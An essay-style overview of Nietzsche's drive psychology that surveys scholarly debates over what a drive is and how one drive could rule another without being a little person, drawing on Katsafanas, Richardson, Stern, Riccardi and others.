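# Nietzsche's drive psychology: the self as an order of ruling and subordinate drives

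## What does Nietzsche say a self is made of?

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) thought that morality, religion and art should be understood through psychology. In his books of the 1880s, he argued that what people call the self consists of many drives rather than being a single, simple thing. A drive is a lasting disposition toward one kind of activity, and it also shapes what a person notices, feels and values. Hunger, for example, disposes someone to look for food and makes the bread on the table stand out and look good. Nietzsche also names drives to tenderness, combat, reflection and benevolence. His German word for a drive is *Trieb*, though he often uses *Instinkt* for the same thing, and commentators still argue over the exact definition.

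Nietzsche scattered his drive psychology across short sections of several books. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche*, any systematic version of it takes a good deal of reconstruction.

Nietzsche's account of the self differs from how most people would describe themselves. They would say there is an "I" who has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. This "I" thinks over what to do, chooses, and by choosing causes the body to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three assumptions that Nietzsche thought morality adds to this picture, all of which he considered false: each person is one indivisible individual who answers for his actions, this individual has a will that can choose among alternatives, and the will stands outside the chain of natural causes.

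### The "I" in "I think"

Nietzsche's best-known argument starts from "I think", which Descartes had treated as beyond doubt. In section 16 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche finds several claims inside it: that something does the thinking, that thinking is an activity with a cause, that the cause is an "I", and that I already know what thinking is, well enough to tell it from willing or feeling. None of these comes with the experience itself. Section 17 adds that a thought comes when "it" wants, not when "I" want. Even "it thinks" doesn't help much, because the "it" is already an interpretation. Nietzsche traces both sentences to a habit of grammar: because a verb needs a subject, people conclude that somebody must be doing the thinking. Physicists once reasoned the same way when they assumed that there was a little lump of matter behind every force, an assumption they later dropped.

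In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche claims that people add a "doer" to a deed, and he illustrates this with lightning. The flash is all there is, but people speak as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. *Against Focusing on the Internal Conditions of Nietzschean Greatness* (Mollison 2023) discusses this example at length.

This argument removes one reason for believing in the "I", that we simply find it in the experience of thinking, but leaves open whether the "I" exists. In the preface, Nietzsche says only that "perhaps" a trick of grammar served dogmatic philosophers as a foundation for their systems, and he lists the old superstition about the soul as another possible foundation. In section 20, he guesses that the concept of the subject is least developed in what linguists then called the Ural-Altaic languages, which included Finnish and Turkish,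 and that philosophers who speak them are likely to see the world differently. He cites nothing written by any such philosopher, and he mixes the guess with talk of racial conditioning.

So the argument from grammar isn't enough on its own, and Mollison finds two further arguments in Nietzsche's work. One is that belief in a doer who was free to act otherwise suits people who want revenge on the strong, because it lets them blame the strong for being strong. Mollison concedes that the belief's origin in revenge doesn't prove it false.

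The other argument is about how little people see of their own motives, and it seems to me to carry most of the weight.

In section 129 of *Daybreak* (1881), Nietzsche describes what happens when someone makes a decision. The person pictures the consequences of several acts, compares them, and arrives at a motive for one. But something else often moves him to act: the way he habitually spends his energy, a nudge from someone he fears or loves, laziness, or some trivial event that excites his imagination. These motives may conflict, but he doesn't notice the conflict. He learns what he did, but not which motive prevailed. In section 115, Nietzsche adds that language has words only for extreme states such as anger, love and pain. The milder states that fill most of a life go unnamed and mostly unnoticed, so a person bases his opinion of himself on the exceptions. On Mollison's reading, people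 then identify with whichever drive prevailed and take its victory for a decision of the "I". Nietzsche holds that even the effort to master a drive comes from a rival drive.

A follower of Kant would reply that experience is unified. The same subject sees the street and hears the bell, and without that unity there would be no experience to analyze. Mollison answers on Nietzsche's behalf with section 354 of *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche conjectures that self-consciousness grew out of the need to communicate. Early humans needed each other's help, and to ask for it they had to know what they lacked and be able to express it. Belief in a unified self made this easier. That explains why people would believe in such a self even if there were none, but it doesn't answer the Kantian's question of how multiple drives could come to share a single field of experience.

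### A society of drives and affects

In section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche rejects the belief that the soul is indestructible, eternal and indivisible, but he keeps the idea of a soul and mocks the naturalists who discard it altogether. He proposes new versions of the idea, among them the soul as "a society constructed out of drives and affects". An affect is a feeling for or against something, such as fear, disgust or attraction.

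In Richard Marshall's interview *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, the Nietzsche scholar Mattia Riccardi suggests that one of Nietzsche's targets here was Friedrich Albert Lange, a philosopher who called for a "psychology without the soul". Riccardi thinks Lange's kind of psychology leaves out the fact that people value things all the time and that these valuations affect how they perceive the world. Nietzsche's appeal to drives brings this valuing back into psychology. Riccardi also says that Nietzsche offers the idea of the soul as a society of drives as a hypothesis and doesn't show that it is true.

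In section 6, Nietzsche describes how the members of this society relate to one another: "every drive craves mastery". In the case of philosophers, he doubts that a drive for knowledge produces their systems, and thinks that some other drive uses knowledge as a tool. This is why a philosopher's morality reveals who he is, by which Nietzsche means the order of rank among his innermost drives, or which ones consistently command and which obey. As an exception, he allows that a drive can be active, even productive, while standing largely apart from the others. In a scholar, something like a drive for knowledge may tick away like a small clockwork while the other drives take no real part, and the scholar's true interests lie with family, money or politics.

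The idea that drives seek mastery is tied to Nietzsche's notion of the will to power. Some readers, including Martin Heidegger, have taken the will to power as a theory of everything that exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most recent scholars treat it as a psychological doctrine, which is all the drive psychology needs. In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, and that staying alive is only a frequent result. A drive, on this view, tends to extend its own activity and to turn the other drives it meets to its own use. This does not require an appetite for power over other people. Mastery also need not destroy what is mastered. In the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche describes how a stronger power takes over a weaker one by giving it a new function, much as societies have kept the same punishments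 while changing their purpose.

Section 19 applies the political picture to the act of willing. Someone who wills himself out of a warm bed on a cold morning (the example is not Nietzsche's) feels the state he is leaving, the state he is heading for, the movement from one to the other, and his muscles getting ready. He also has a thought that commands him to get up now, and an affect, a feeling of superiority over something in him that must obey. He both gives the order and carries it out, but the word "I" covers both roles, and he overlooks the obeying. People mostly will things when they can expect obedience, so the action usually follows, and he credits it entirely to his will. Nietzsche compares him to a ruling class that treats the community's successes as its own. For Nietzsche, the feeling of free will is the pleasure of someone who identifies with the commander. This explains rather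 well why willing feels simple when it isn't, but section 19 doesn't answer the harder question of how one part of a person could command another.

### Books and notebooks

Oddly, section 19 never mentions drives. It describes the body as a society of many "souls". Riccardi points out in *Virtuous Homunculi* that the printer's manuscript still had the formula from section 12 here too, and that Nietzsche removed it at the last stage.

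Some of Nietzsche's contemporaries believed that one body contains many souls. In an 1878 lecture, the zoologist Ernst Haeckel said that every cell has a soul. In an 1880 book that Nietzsche knew, the French philosopher Alfred Fouillée described organisms as societies of tiny animals and said that every element of a living body has some latent consciousness. Alfred Espinas, whose book on animal societies Nietzsche read in German translation, wrote that subordination among primates requires a leader who both commands and guides. As Riccardi says of Fouillée, Nietzsche's reading a book with similar ideas doesn't prove much.

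Nietzsche's debt to Georg Schneider, an early Darwinian student of animal behaviour and the will, is more definite. Riccardi told Marshall that Schneider was the most relevant direct scientific source for Nietzsche's mature drive psychology. But Schneider's drives are passing impulses that set off a movement at once, whereas Nietzsche's are lasting dispositions, as they were for Schopenhauer and for Nietzsche's former friend Paul Rée. This difference matters because a passing impulse could prevail over another drive but could hardly keep a rank above it.

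In his notebooks from 1884 to 1886, Nietzsche largely follows Haeckel and Fouillée. He describes the body as an alliance of living beings, each with its own will, which feel, think and communicate at lightning speed. Wotling accepts this as Nietzsche's considered view. Riccardi rejects this reading, partly because it would fill a person with tiny conscious agents, and partly because the notes mention living beings and cells but not drives. The published books make drives the basic parts of the self and leave out the thinking cells. Nietzsche seems to have tried the idea and dropped it.

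The books deserve more weight mainly because Nietzsche chose what to print, whereas the notebooks show what he was trying out. Scholars still use the notebooks, which contain some of his bluntest statements, including the remark that every drive is "a kind of lust to rule". Riccardi suggests that the phrase "many souls", which Nietzsche did print in section 19, marks drives as both bodily and mental. This reading fits, but it is a guess about why Nietzsche changed a line at the last minute.

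### The body, chance and inner war

Nietzsche ties the self to the body most strongly in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), a philosophical story told largely in speeches. In "On the Despisers of the Body", Zarathustra says that the soul is only a word for something about the body. The body is a "great reason", "a multiplicity with one sense", and the conscious mind is a small reason that serves as its tool. When the body hurts, the ego thinks about how to stop the pain, which Zarathustra says is the purpose of its thinking. He adds that the body "does not say I, but does I", meaning that whatever unity a person has lies in how the whole organism acts.

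Zarathustra also speaks of a "self" that commands from behind thoughts and feelings. He identifies this self with the body, which is a multiplicity rather than a single ruler. The next speech describes conflict within that multiplicity. Zarathustra says that a person's virtues grow out of his passions and that each virtue demands all of his strength. He calls the person with only one virtue lucky, and says that many have killed themselves because they were weary of being a battlefield.

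Nobody plans the arrangement, either. In section 119 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche argues that each drive lives on experiences that give it something to do, and that daily life hands these out at random. Some drives starve and others overeat. He compares a person to a polyp, a sea creature whose arms grow or wither depending on what drifts past, so that the full-grown animal is as accidental as its feeding. A drive that gets nothing for a few days or months withers like a plant without rain. (He warns that his talk of gratification and discharge is metaphor.)

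Drives also affect what an experience is. Suppose that someone laughs at you in the market place. One person picks a quarrel, another checks his clothes, another starts reflecting on the nature of laughter, and another is glad to have added to the day's cheerfulness. Nietzsche says that in each case a drive has found an opportunity to satisfy itself, and that which drive does so depends on which was at its height and on what kind of person was laughed at. As further evidence, he describes a morning when a man collapsed in front of him and he helped without feeling fear or sympathy. He thinks that if he had known the day before that this would happen, he would have lain awake all night, because his drives would have had time to imagine the scene. These are good illustrations, though someone who doubted that there were drives could explain both by mood or habit.

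If chance determines which drives are fed, many people will end up with drives that conflict. In section 200 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche attributes this condition to the mixing of races. He relies on a theory of inherited character that modern biology doesn't support, but his contrast between two types of conflicted people doesn't require it. Most are weak and want an end to "the war that he is". They picture happiness as rest. For a few, the same conflict is a stimulus, provided that they can also control and outwit themselves. His examples are Alcibiades, Caesar, the medieval emperor Frederick II and perhaps Leonardo da Vinci. He insists that both types come from the same causes.

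For Nietzsche, a self is an order of drives, with no separate owner. People achieve unity to different degrees, and nobody has it simply by being a person. Mollison notes that scholars have worried about whether Nietzsche can both deny that the self is a unity and praise people for becoming unified. He can, as long as the unity he denies is the kind a self is supposed to have from the start. But Caesar and the man who longs for rest both have drives in some order, so being one self must require more than having an order.

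## What is a drive?

Commentators have defined Nietzsche's drives in four main ways, and much of the disagreement comes from his choice of verbs. He writes that drives interpret and evaluate the world, take up perspectives and even philosophize. People do these things, and it isn't obvious how a part of a person could. In his handbook chapter *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013), Paul Katsafanas reviews the earlier definitions before offering his own. His example of an aggressive man who is rude to a cashier because she seems distracted is useful for comparing them.

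### Small agents and mere tendencies

The most literal definition makes each drive an agent. Peter Poellner argued in 1995 that Nietzsche ultimately treats drives as agents rather than as features of agents. His evidence is that Nietzsche describes drives as desiring, interpreting, commanding and obeying. These words normally imply consciousness, since nobody can interpret a text without being aware of it. Leslie Paul Thiele had gone further in 1990, describing drives that have political relations with one another and a ruling drive that supplies its own agenda and worldview. On this definition, the rude customer has a small aggressor inside him who notices the cashier, takes offence and gets his way over the other drives.

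Katsafanas objects that each of Thiele's drives would need to perceive, communicate and reason, which is hard to believe. Such drives would also explain very little. To explain how a person can take offence, it doesn't help to say that something inside him took offence (philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after the Latin for "little man"). Poellner, who saw the difficulty himself, could find no way for a drive to be an agent without being conscious, and concluded that Nietzsche's remarks about unconscious drives can't be defended. Katsafanas also argues that Nietzsche wanted to change the idea of a self, whereas this reading only multiplies selves. That objection is less persuasive, since Nietzsche also proposes in section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil* that we think of the soul as a plurality of subjects.

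At the other extreme, some commentators treat a drive as an ordinary tendency, so that the rude customer is simply someone who tends to be rude. Christopher Janaway calls a drive "a relatively stable tendency to activate behavior of some kind", and he wonders whether drives and affects differ at all. Richard Schacht applies the word to any firmly established and reasonably specific disposition, however the person acquired it.

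Nothing in Schacht's definition is mysterious, but it is far too broad. Katsafanas imagines someone who always scratches his head while thinking. The habit is firm and specific, so it would count as a drive, yet it makes no sense to ask what the habit evaluates or how it interprets the world. The same is true of a firm disposition to forget one's keys every morning. If Nietzsche meant anything by saying that drives evaluate, a drive must be a special kind of disposition.

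### Dispositions selected for a result

In *Nietzsche's New Darwinism* (2004), John Richardson defined a drive as a disposition that "was selected for a certain result". This selection is mainly Darwinian. People have the disposition now because ancestors who had it left more descendants, thanks to something it tended to bring about. In *Replies* (2021), Richardson notes that social selection has also shaped human drives. The result a drive was selected for is its goal, and it distinguishes that drive from others. Drives can therefore have goals without having minds, much as a heart is for pumping blood without planning to. By this definition, a tendency to scratch one's head is not a drive unless scratching once benefited people's ancestors.

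Richardson adds that drives are "plastic", meaning that they lead to the same result by different routes. Katsafanas, in *Value, Affect, Drive*, illustrates this with hunger, which may lead someone to hunt, pick up a fork or go into a shop. Someone who can't be cruel to others may be cruel to himself. Richardson then identifies a drive's values with its goals. Suppose that aggression spread because it won people food or standing. The customer's rudeness is one of many routes to that result, and his aggressive drive values the result even if he has never thought about it.

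Katsafanas objects that selection can dispose people toward something they don't value. A typical religious ascetic believes that sex is bad and celibacy is good, yet natural selection has given him a strong disposition toward sex. On Richardson's definition he values sex, but most people would say that he doesn't. Katsafanas also describes an alcoholic who finds his own addiction reprehensible. His craving is as plastic as any drive, since he will look for a party if the bar is closed, but he hardly values alcohol. The alcoholic is the weaker example, because Richardson's definition requires selection as well as plasticity, and the craving for drink, unlike the disposition toward sex, wasn't selected.

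Richardson had anticipated this kind of objection. People usually call something a value when they can put it into words and consult it in making decisions. According to Richardson, Nietzsche thinks that the values with real influence are built into the body and that their conscious expression is secondary. On this reading, the ascetic does value sex, whatever he says about it. Richardson later called the bodily kind "body-values" and the conscious kind "agent-values".

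Katsafanas accepts that one can read Nietzsche this way, but he thinks a value must be able to conflict with what a person is disposed to do. Part of this dispute is about the word "value", since both sides agree that the ascetic is drawn to sex and condemns it. But Nietzsche also claims that drives explain people's conscious moral judgments, and distinguishing two kinds of value doesn't explain how a drive toward sex, or any other drive, could lead someone to judge what is good.

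### Dispositions that change how things look

For Katsafanas, a drive is a disposition that induces an affective orientation, a set of feelings, perceptions and thoughts that make some things stand out and seem worth pursuing. He draws partly on Schopenhauer and partly on Richardson's first book on Nietzsche, which located value in how things matter to a will.

Writers on animal instinct had long wondered how animals could act for ends they knew nothing about. Schneider, a student of animal behaviour whom Nietzsche read, gave the example of the cuckoo, who is excited to lay her egg by the sight of a certain kind of nest with eggs in it. She lays it there, though she cannot know that another bird will sit on it. On Katsafanas's reading, she may know what she is doing but not its purpose.

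Schopenhauer thought human love worked in the same way. A man in love believes that one particular woman will make him boundlessly happy, and he schemes to win her, but the drive behind his scheming aims at reproduction, which he may not want. Katsafanas illustrates this with Proust's character Swann, who at first thinks Odette's features too sharp and her eyes tired. Once he loves her, he sees the beauty of Florentine paintings in the same face. Later he can't believe he wasted years on a woman who wasn't his type.

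Nietzsche speaks of drives coloring or gilding the world where Schopenhauer speaks of illusions. In section 119 of *Daybreak*, he observes that a sleeper hears much the same bells and feels much the same bedclothes every night, yet has a tender dream one night and an adventurous one another. He concludes that a different drive was interpreting the same stimuli each time. He says that waking life allows less freedom of interpretation but is not essentially different. Dreams could vary for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence. The claim about waking life is easier to accept in Katsafanas's modest form, that experience depends partly on a person's drives and partly on the facts.

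Drives can affect both what a person notices and how it appears to him. Someone hungry, for example, notices every restaurant on the street. Katsafanas illustrates the second effect with an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a jealous woman finds her daughter-in-law brusque and juvenile. After she examines her own motives, the same behavior strikes her as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Both times, her evaluation is part of how she sees the behavior, rather than a judgment she adds after seeing it neutrally. A drive evaluates in the sense that it leads a person to experience things as already good or bad, which a mere habit, such as scratching one's head, does not do.

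Katsafanas also uses Freud's distinction between a drive's aim and its object. The aim is the activity that the drive always disposes a person toward, and the object is whatever he happens to carry out that activity on. The aim of the aggressive drive is aggressive activity, and its object may be a cashier, a punching bag or a video game. Drives are also constant in the sense that they keep returning, though they aren't active at every moment. An ordinary desire usually ends when a person gets what he wanted, as the desire for an aspirin ends when he takes one. A hard game of basketball may quiet the aggressive drive for an evening, but the drive will return.

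The distinction also shows a problem with defining drives by what they were selected for. The sex drive presumably exists because it led to reproduction, but people still want sex when they don't want children. Katsafanas therefore takes its aim to be sexual activity, and suspects that Schopenhauer confused the drive's aim with its function.

Many desires begin with something outside a person, as when he passes an ice cream shop on a hot day and wants ice cream. Hunger can begin with no food in sight, and it won't go away until he eats. Katsafanas thinks that drives in general work like hunger. When a drive is active and has no suitable object, the person tends to see whatever is there as suitable. For example, a customer with an active aggressive drive takes a cashier's distraction for a personal snub, though she has done nothing to him, and a rude remark then seems to him a fair response.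 Mark Alfano's draft review of Katsafanas's book *The Nietzschean Self* has a similar example, in which an aggressive drive makes someone see a quick smile as a sneer.

This definition explains more about the customer than the other three. If we posit an inner aggressor, we still have to explain why it is aggressive, and a tendency to be rude only restates what he did. Natural selection may explain why human beings are aggressive, but not why this man feels insulted when other customers don't, or why he is sure that he was in the right. But if anything can be a drive's object, it becomes too easy to attribute a drive to someone after the fact. The definition can still be tested by looking at what the man does when he has no chance to be rude to cashiers. If he has an aggressive drive, he should find somebody else to be rude to. If he doesn't find anyone else, he had a grudge against cashiers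 rather than an aggressive drive.

### What it takes to value something

In *Value, Affect, Drive*, Katsafanas turns this into a condition for valuing. A person values something if and only if a drive gives him a positive affective orientation toward it and he does not disapprove of that orientation. Requiring a drive excludes passing fancies. Someone who feels like skydiving once, thinks it would be exhilarating and then forgets about it does not value skydiving. The requirement that the person not disapprove means that an ascetic who is drawn to sex but condemns the attraction does not value sex.

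Poellner, along with Maudemarie Clark and David Dudrick, had proposed the stricter condition that the person must regard his feeling as justified. Katsafanas thinks this is too intellectual for Nietzsche, who describes a Christian believing in monogamy out of habit, with no reasons to offer. Nietzsche also says that many scientists are committed to an ascetic ideal without realizing it. Since they don't know they have this attraction, they can't approve of it, though they can fail to disapprove of it. On Katsafanas's condition, then, people value the aims of their drives by default, and not valuing them takes some effort.

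Sebastian Gardner raises a different worry when he asks how anyone could go on valuing something after learning that it looks good to him only because of a drive. Katsafanas answers that it depends on the value. Someone may know that he likes wine only because he grew up among wine drinkers, and still happily go on valuing it. A Christian who came to think the same about his faith would have more trouble, because faith seems to demand a better basis than upbringing.

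Disapproval itself is the harder problem. Katsafanas counts explicit judgments, a bad conscience, and even feelings of doubt or dissatisfaction as disapproval. Taken strictly, this would mean that a doctor with doubts about her work no longer values it. Also, on Nietzsche's view of self-mastery, the ascetic's disapproval is presumably one drive working against another, so Katsafanas needs a reason why it should stop the attraction from counting as a value.

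In the doctoral thesis *The Drives and Affects in Nietzsche's Accounts of Knowledge, Freedom, and Affirmation*, Boddicker proposes instead that valuing something involves a positive affective orientation induced by one's strongest drives. This fits Nietzsche's remark that a philosopher's morality reveals the order of rank among his drives. But if the ascetic's sex drive is stronger than the drive opposing it, then on this view he values sex, which is the result Katsafanas wanted to avoid.

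### What Richardson changed in 2020

Richardson revised his definition in *Nietzsche's Values* (2020). Doyle's *Nietzsche on Power and Value* (2021) quotes him as defining drives as "dispositions selected to pursue activities by the guidance of signs", and drives adjust those signs according to how successful the activity has felt. Drives are still selected, but a value is now a sign that guides a drive, whereas in 2004 it was the drive's goal.

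Alex Silk (2021), in a review also titled *Nietzsche's Values*, gives the example of someone with a drive for eating who smells a cookie. His attention goes to it, his mouth waters, he walks over and eats it, and he feels that the eating is going well. That feeling makes him readier to follow the smell of cookies next time. The smell of cookies, unlike the smell of garbage, is one of his drive's values. The rude customer's drive would treat a distracted look as a sign of an opening for aggression. If his outburst made him feel powerful, he would respond to such looks more readily in future.

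The change brings Richardson closer to Katsafanas, because a drive now evaluates partly by affecting what stands out to a person. It also lets a drive's values change within one lifetime, even though selection produced the drive. Richardson has also become more confident about selection. In his *Replies*, he recalls that his first book on Nietzsche, in 1996, treated will to power as the essence of everything. His 2004 book presented the Darwinian account as a minority view within Nietzsche's writings, and he now thinks it coheres better with Nietzsche's other views.

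Doyle disagrees with Richardson, who makes drives products of evolution. She holds that Nietzsche's drives are will to power by their own nature and that they mainly shape other things. She cites a passage in *The Gay Science* where Nietzsche compares the cause of an action to a powder keg that a match merely sets off. Richardson takes the keg as an analogy, pointing out that Nietzsche would otherwise have to mean that gunpowder wills to explode. He adds that drives can both shape and be shaped, so he sees no reason to choose. Richardson's case is stronger, though he agrees that Nietzsche often describes will to power as the essence of the world.

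Silk's complaints are more damaging. Richardson says that affects have values too, because they feel growth or decline. Silk objects that the person who is angry does the feeling, rather than the anger itself. If jealousy is the feeling that a rival is ahead, its values would seem to include seeing the rival lead on a scoreboard. Silk can't see what that has to do with values, which are normally things that people think worth promoting. Silk also found nearly 200 uses of scare quotes in the book's 34-page chapter on drives, many of them around words for aiming and intending. Richardson evidently still had trouble with Nietzsche's use of such words for drives.

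The new definition doesn't settle the case of the ascetic, either. Katsafanas (2021), in *Review of John Richardson, Nietzsche's Values*, describes an ascetic who feels guilty and defiled whenever he thinks about sex, and sees no plausible sense in which such a man values sex. Richardson replies that they disagree about what Nietzsche means by value, and that Katsafanas keeps closer to the ordinary notion. But Richardson also explains more fully than before how the two kinds of value are connected. He argues that drives can mistake a moral value for a way to grow, and that a bad conscience attracts people because it gives an outlet to aggressive drives that society has frustrated. If so, the ascetic's condemnation of sex also comes from a drive, which is the kind of explanation Katsafanas had asked for.

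Katsafanas also thinks that Richardson separates animal drives too sharply from the drives that society has added. In section 105 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche says that most people act all their lives for a phantom of their ego that has formed in other people's heads. Katsafanas takes him to mean that there is no truer self underneath that could be freed from society.

### Did Nietzsche have an account of drives?

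Tom Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, argues that Nietzsche has no coherent account of drives for such definitions to capture. In his view, Nietzsche contradicts himself about what drives are, how much anyone can know about them, and how they relate to conscious thought. Stern's claim is that nobody can make what Nietzsche says coherent without ignoring important passages that he published, not that Nietzsche's account is unfinished or wrong.

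Nietzsche calls many different things drives, including hope, pity, stubbornness, benevolence, revenge, obedience, doubting, research, and a drive for "gentle sunlight and little talking". Hunger, a favorite example among commentators, appears as a drive only once in the published works, in a passage where Nietzsche says that it is not typical. He sometimes calls revenge and fear drives and sometimes calls them affects. In some places he seems to use "affect" and "instinct" to mean the same thing, and in others he contrasts them.

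The items on this list vary, but they don't contradict each other, and a definition that says what drives do, rather than where they come from, can cover most of them. For example, someone with a lasting disposition to doubt will notice the gaps in an argument and enjoy finding them. This favors Katsafanas over Richardson, since it is hard to see how selection would explain a drive for gentle sunlight. The labels are loose, but so are English ones, since "anger" can mean a fit of temper or a lifelong disposition to have them. This reply works fairly well, but it relies on a distinction that Nietzsche didn't keep to.

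Stern's point about knowledge is harder to answer. Nietzsche says that all actions are essentially unknown, that a person can hardly name even his cruder drives, and that words like "anger" refer only to extreme states. Yet he explains the characters of Wagner and of whole peoples by their drives, and tells readers that what they take for pity gratifies something less noble. Stern knows of no attempt to reconcile these claims.

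Section 119 of *Daybreak* is about how little a person knows of his own drives, which leaves open what other people might see of them. Nietzsche also compares the conscious part of an action to a skin, which "betrays something but conceals even more". Someone who has watched a friend for years may well notice a drive that the friend has missed because he attends to his own reasons. This would justify some rough diagnoses, but hardly the confident ones Nietzsche likes to give. If the names of the drives are misleading, they mislead the observer as well.

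Stern finds four different positions in Nietzsche on conscious thought. Drives overrule deliberation, or they manipulate it, or they alone cause our actions while it has no effect, or deliberation is nothing but drives interacting. In section 129 of *Daybreak*, deliberation is one important motive among several that compete. *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) says that there are no mental causes.

Defenders of a single theory usually treat the more extreme statements as exaggeration. But in *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche says that beliefs are weak compared with instincts, then adds that, "more strictly speaking", the whole notion of mental causes is false, and people don't normally introduce an exaggeration with those words. Gardner assigns the conflicting claims to separate projects, one theoretical and one practical. Stern answers that some of the weaker claims are theoretical too. In section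 354 of *The Gay Science*, for instance, Nietzsche argues that animals wouldn't have developed anything as complicated as consciousness if it served no purpose.

In section 109 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche calls the intellect the blind tool of a drive, but in section 560 he says that people can tend their drives as a gardener tends plants. Both passages are in the same book, so supposing that he changed his mind does little to explain the difference. His books therefore leave open whether conscious choice has effects, and a definition of drives won't settle this.

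Stern shows that Katsafanas's account as a whole has to discount some published passages, although Katsafanas says that his interpretation of choice doesn't require this. These passages include the denials of mental causes and several in which drives seem to perceive things for themselves. In *Twilight of the Idols*, a cannon shot reaches a sleeper's ears, and a drive keeps it out of his consciousness until the dream contains a story to explain it. Stern infers that the drive must have registered the sound first. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche says that drives fighting one another know very well how to hurt each other.

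Stern also doubts that Katsafanas can say that drives "make things salient" without turning them into agents again. A writer who italicizes a word makes it salient, and to do so he must know both the text and his readers. This objection is weaker, because something can make things salient without knowing anything, as a bruise on the arm makes every touch there noticeable. Katsafanas's definition withstands Stern's criticism as an account of what Nietzsche should have said about drives, and often did say, but not as an account of everything he wrote.

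Stern doesn't object to a theory that is merely inspired by Nietzsche, provided its author admits where it departs from him. Richardson comes close to admitting this. He writes that Nietzsche explored contrary paths on nearly every topic, and Richardson says he aimed to organize these ideas into the most plausible position he could. Stern prefers to read Nietzsche as an experimenter who attacks from every side the belief that people weigh their options correctly, choose what they think right and act because of that choice. He concedes that he hasn't shown that this reading is better.

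Even Stern grants that Nietzsche makes two rough claims throughout his books: people act as a result of drives that battle one another, and conscious deliberation doesn't accurately reflect the battle. Neither claim explains how one drive could rule another for years rather than beat it once.

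## How can one drive rule another without being a small person?

Nietzsche writes that some drives command and others obey. Someone who obeys an order has heard it, understood it and gone along with it, and it is hard to see how a drive could do all this. But "command" and "obey" may be shorthand for something simpler, as when people say that a thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees. Commentators disagree about how to take these words, and some of their readings still treat drives as small people.

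### Two versions of the fallacy

Riccardi separates two versions of the homunculus fallacy. The mereological fallacy is attributing to a part what only the whole can have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of pain. When someone stubs his toe, certain nerve fibers carry the signal, but the person is in pain, not the fibers. The explanatory fallacy is explaining an ability by a part that already has it, as when someone cites an inner aggressor to explain why a man took offence.

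Nietzsche knew the explanatory version well. In section 11 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he mocks Kant for explaining how people can make a certain kind of judgment by saying, in effect, that they have an ability to make it. Riccardi also cites section 109 of *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche warns against seeing human traits in nature. So Nietzsche had reasons to keep small people out of his psychology, though this doesn't prove that he succeeded.

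The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that describing inner parts as if they were people can be harmless. His model was how programmers worked, which he recalled in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008). A programmer who wanted a computer to understand questions in English first divided the job among evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, which were little people on the flow chart. The programmer then divided each of them into smaller, less clever ones until the parts only added and subtracted. A machine can do that, so nothing in the finished explanation needs to be a person.

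On this view, inner parts are acceptable if each is simpler than the whole whose ability it explains, if one can keep breaking them down until only plain causes remain, and if they have nothing, such as pain, that only a whole person or animal can have. Riccardi calls parts that pass these tests virtuous homunculi. The commentators on Nietzsche rely on Dennett's 1978 version of the view. He later revised it, and Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suspect that the revision matters more than he realized.

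Katsafanas had suggested a seemingly quicker solution, which is that a drive can't evaluate or interpret anything by itself but can as part of a whole organism. Riccardi agrees that drives exist only in bodies, but he doesn't think this removes the difficulty, since a small person who could live only inside a body would still be a small person. Riccardi cites the philosopher Geert Keil, who found the same problem in Plato, Aristotle, Kant and Freud, and concludes that anyone who divides the mind into parts has to face it. For Nietzsche, that means explaining what happens when one drive "commands" another.

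### Drives that perceive one another

Patrick Wotling, who accepts the notebooks' picture of the body as an alliance of living beings, takes the language of command and obedience most literally. On his reading, a drive involves an elementary, unconscious apparatus for perceiving. Drives perceive one another, which lets them communicate, and by communicating they come to command, obey and agree. Riccardi calls this the vitalistic reading, because Wotling finds something like a mind in the smallest parts of a living thing.

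He objects that Wotling commits the mereological fallacy by attributing perception and even consciousness to drives. He also thinks this kind of vitalism conflicts with Nietzsche's wider aims. This vitalism comes from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), who held that every living body is full of other living beings, each with a ruling soul. Nietzsche rejected explaining nature in terms of purposes, and in one note he called Leibniz's view a disguised polytheism.

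Wotling has a fair answer to the charge about consciousness. In section 354 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche says that people could think, feel, will and remember without any of it entering consciousness. If a whole person can perceive unconsciously, a drive that perceives need not be conscious. Wotling could add that the idea also appears outside the notebooks, since section 333 of the same book describes instincts that know how to make themselves felt by one another.

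One drive can perceive another without being a small person, as long as perceiving is understood as a very simple response. An amoeba responds to nearby food, and one drive might respond to another's activity in much the same sense. It is harder to find an equally simple form of communication. To obey a command rather than just be pushed, a drive would have to tell commands from other influences, and nothing as simple as an amoeba does that.

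One drive may still seem to understand another in some cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who binge eats to hurt himself because society forbids him to hurt others. It's as if his aggression had noticed his hunger and seen a use for it, a capacity the encyclopedia calls "drive-reading". But he may have overeaten once and found that the discomfort relieved his anger. Many animals learn connections of this kind, and if he did too, his aggression could use his hunger without either drive knowing anything about the other.

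### Drives that recognize a right to rule

Clark and Dudrick, in their 2012 book on *Beyond Good and Evil*, begin with political authority. A ruler holds power partly because others accept his right to it, and he usually isn't the strongest person in the country. In the same way, they argue, one drive ranks above another because the other drives recognize it "as having a right to win", and not because it tends to win. They place this order in what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where one thing justifies another rather than causing it. As support they cite section 373 of *The Gay Science*, in which Nietzsche says that someone who judged a piece of music by what he could count in it would have understood nothing of the music. They think a purely causal account of the soul would miss as much.

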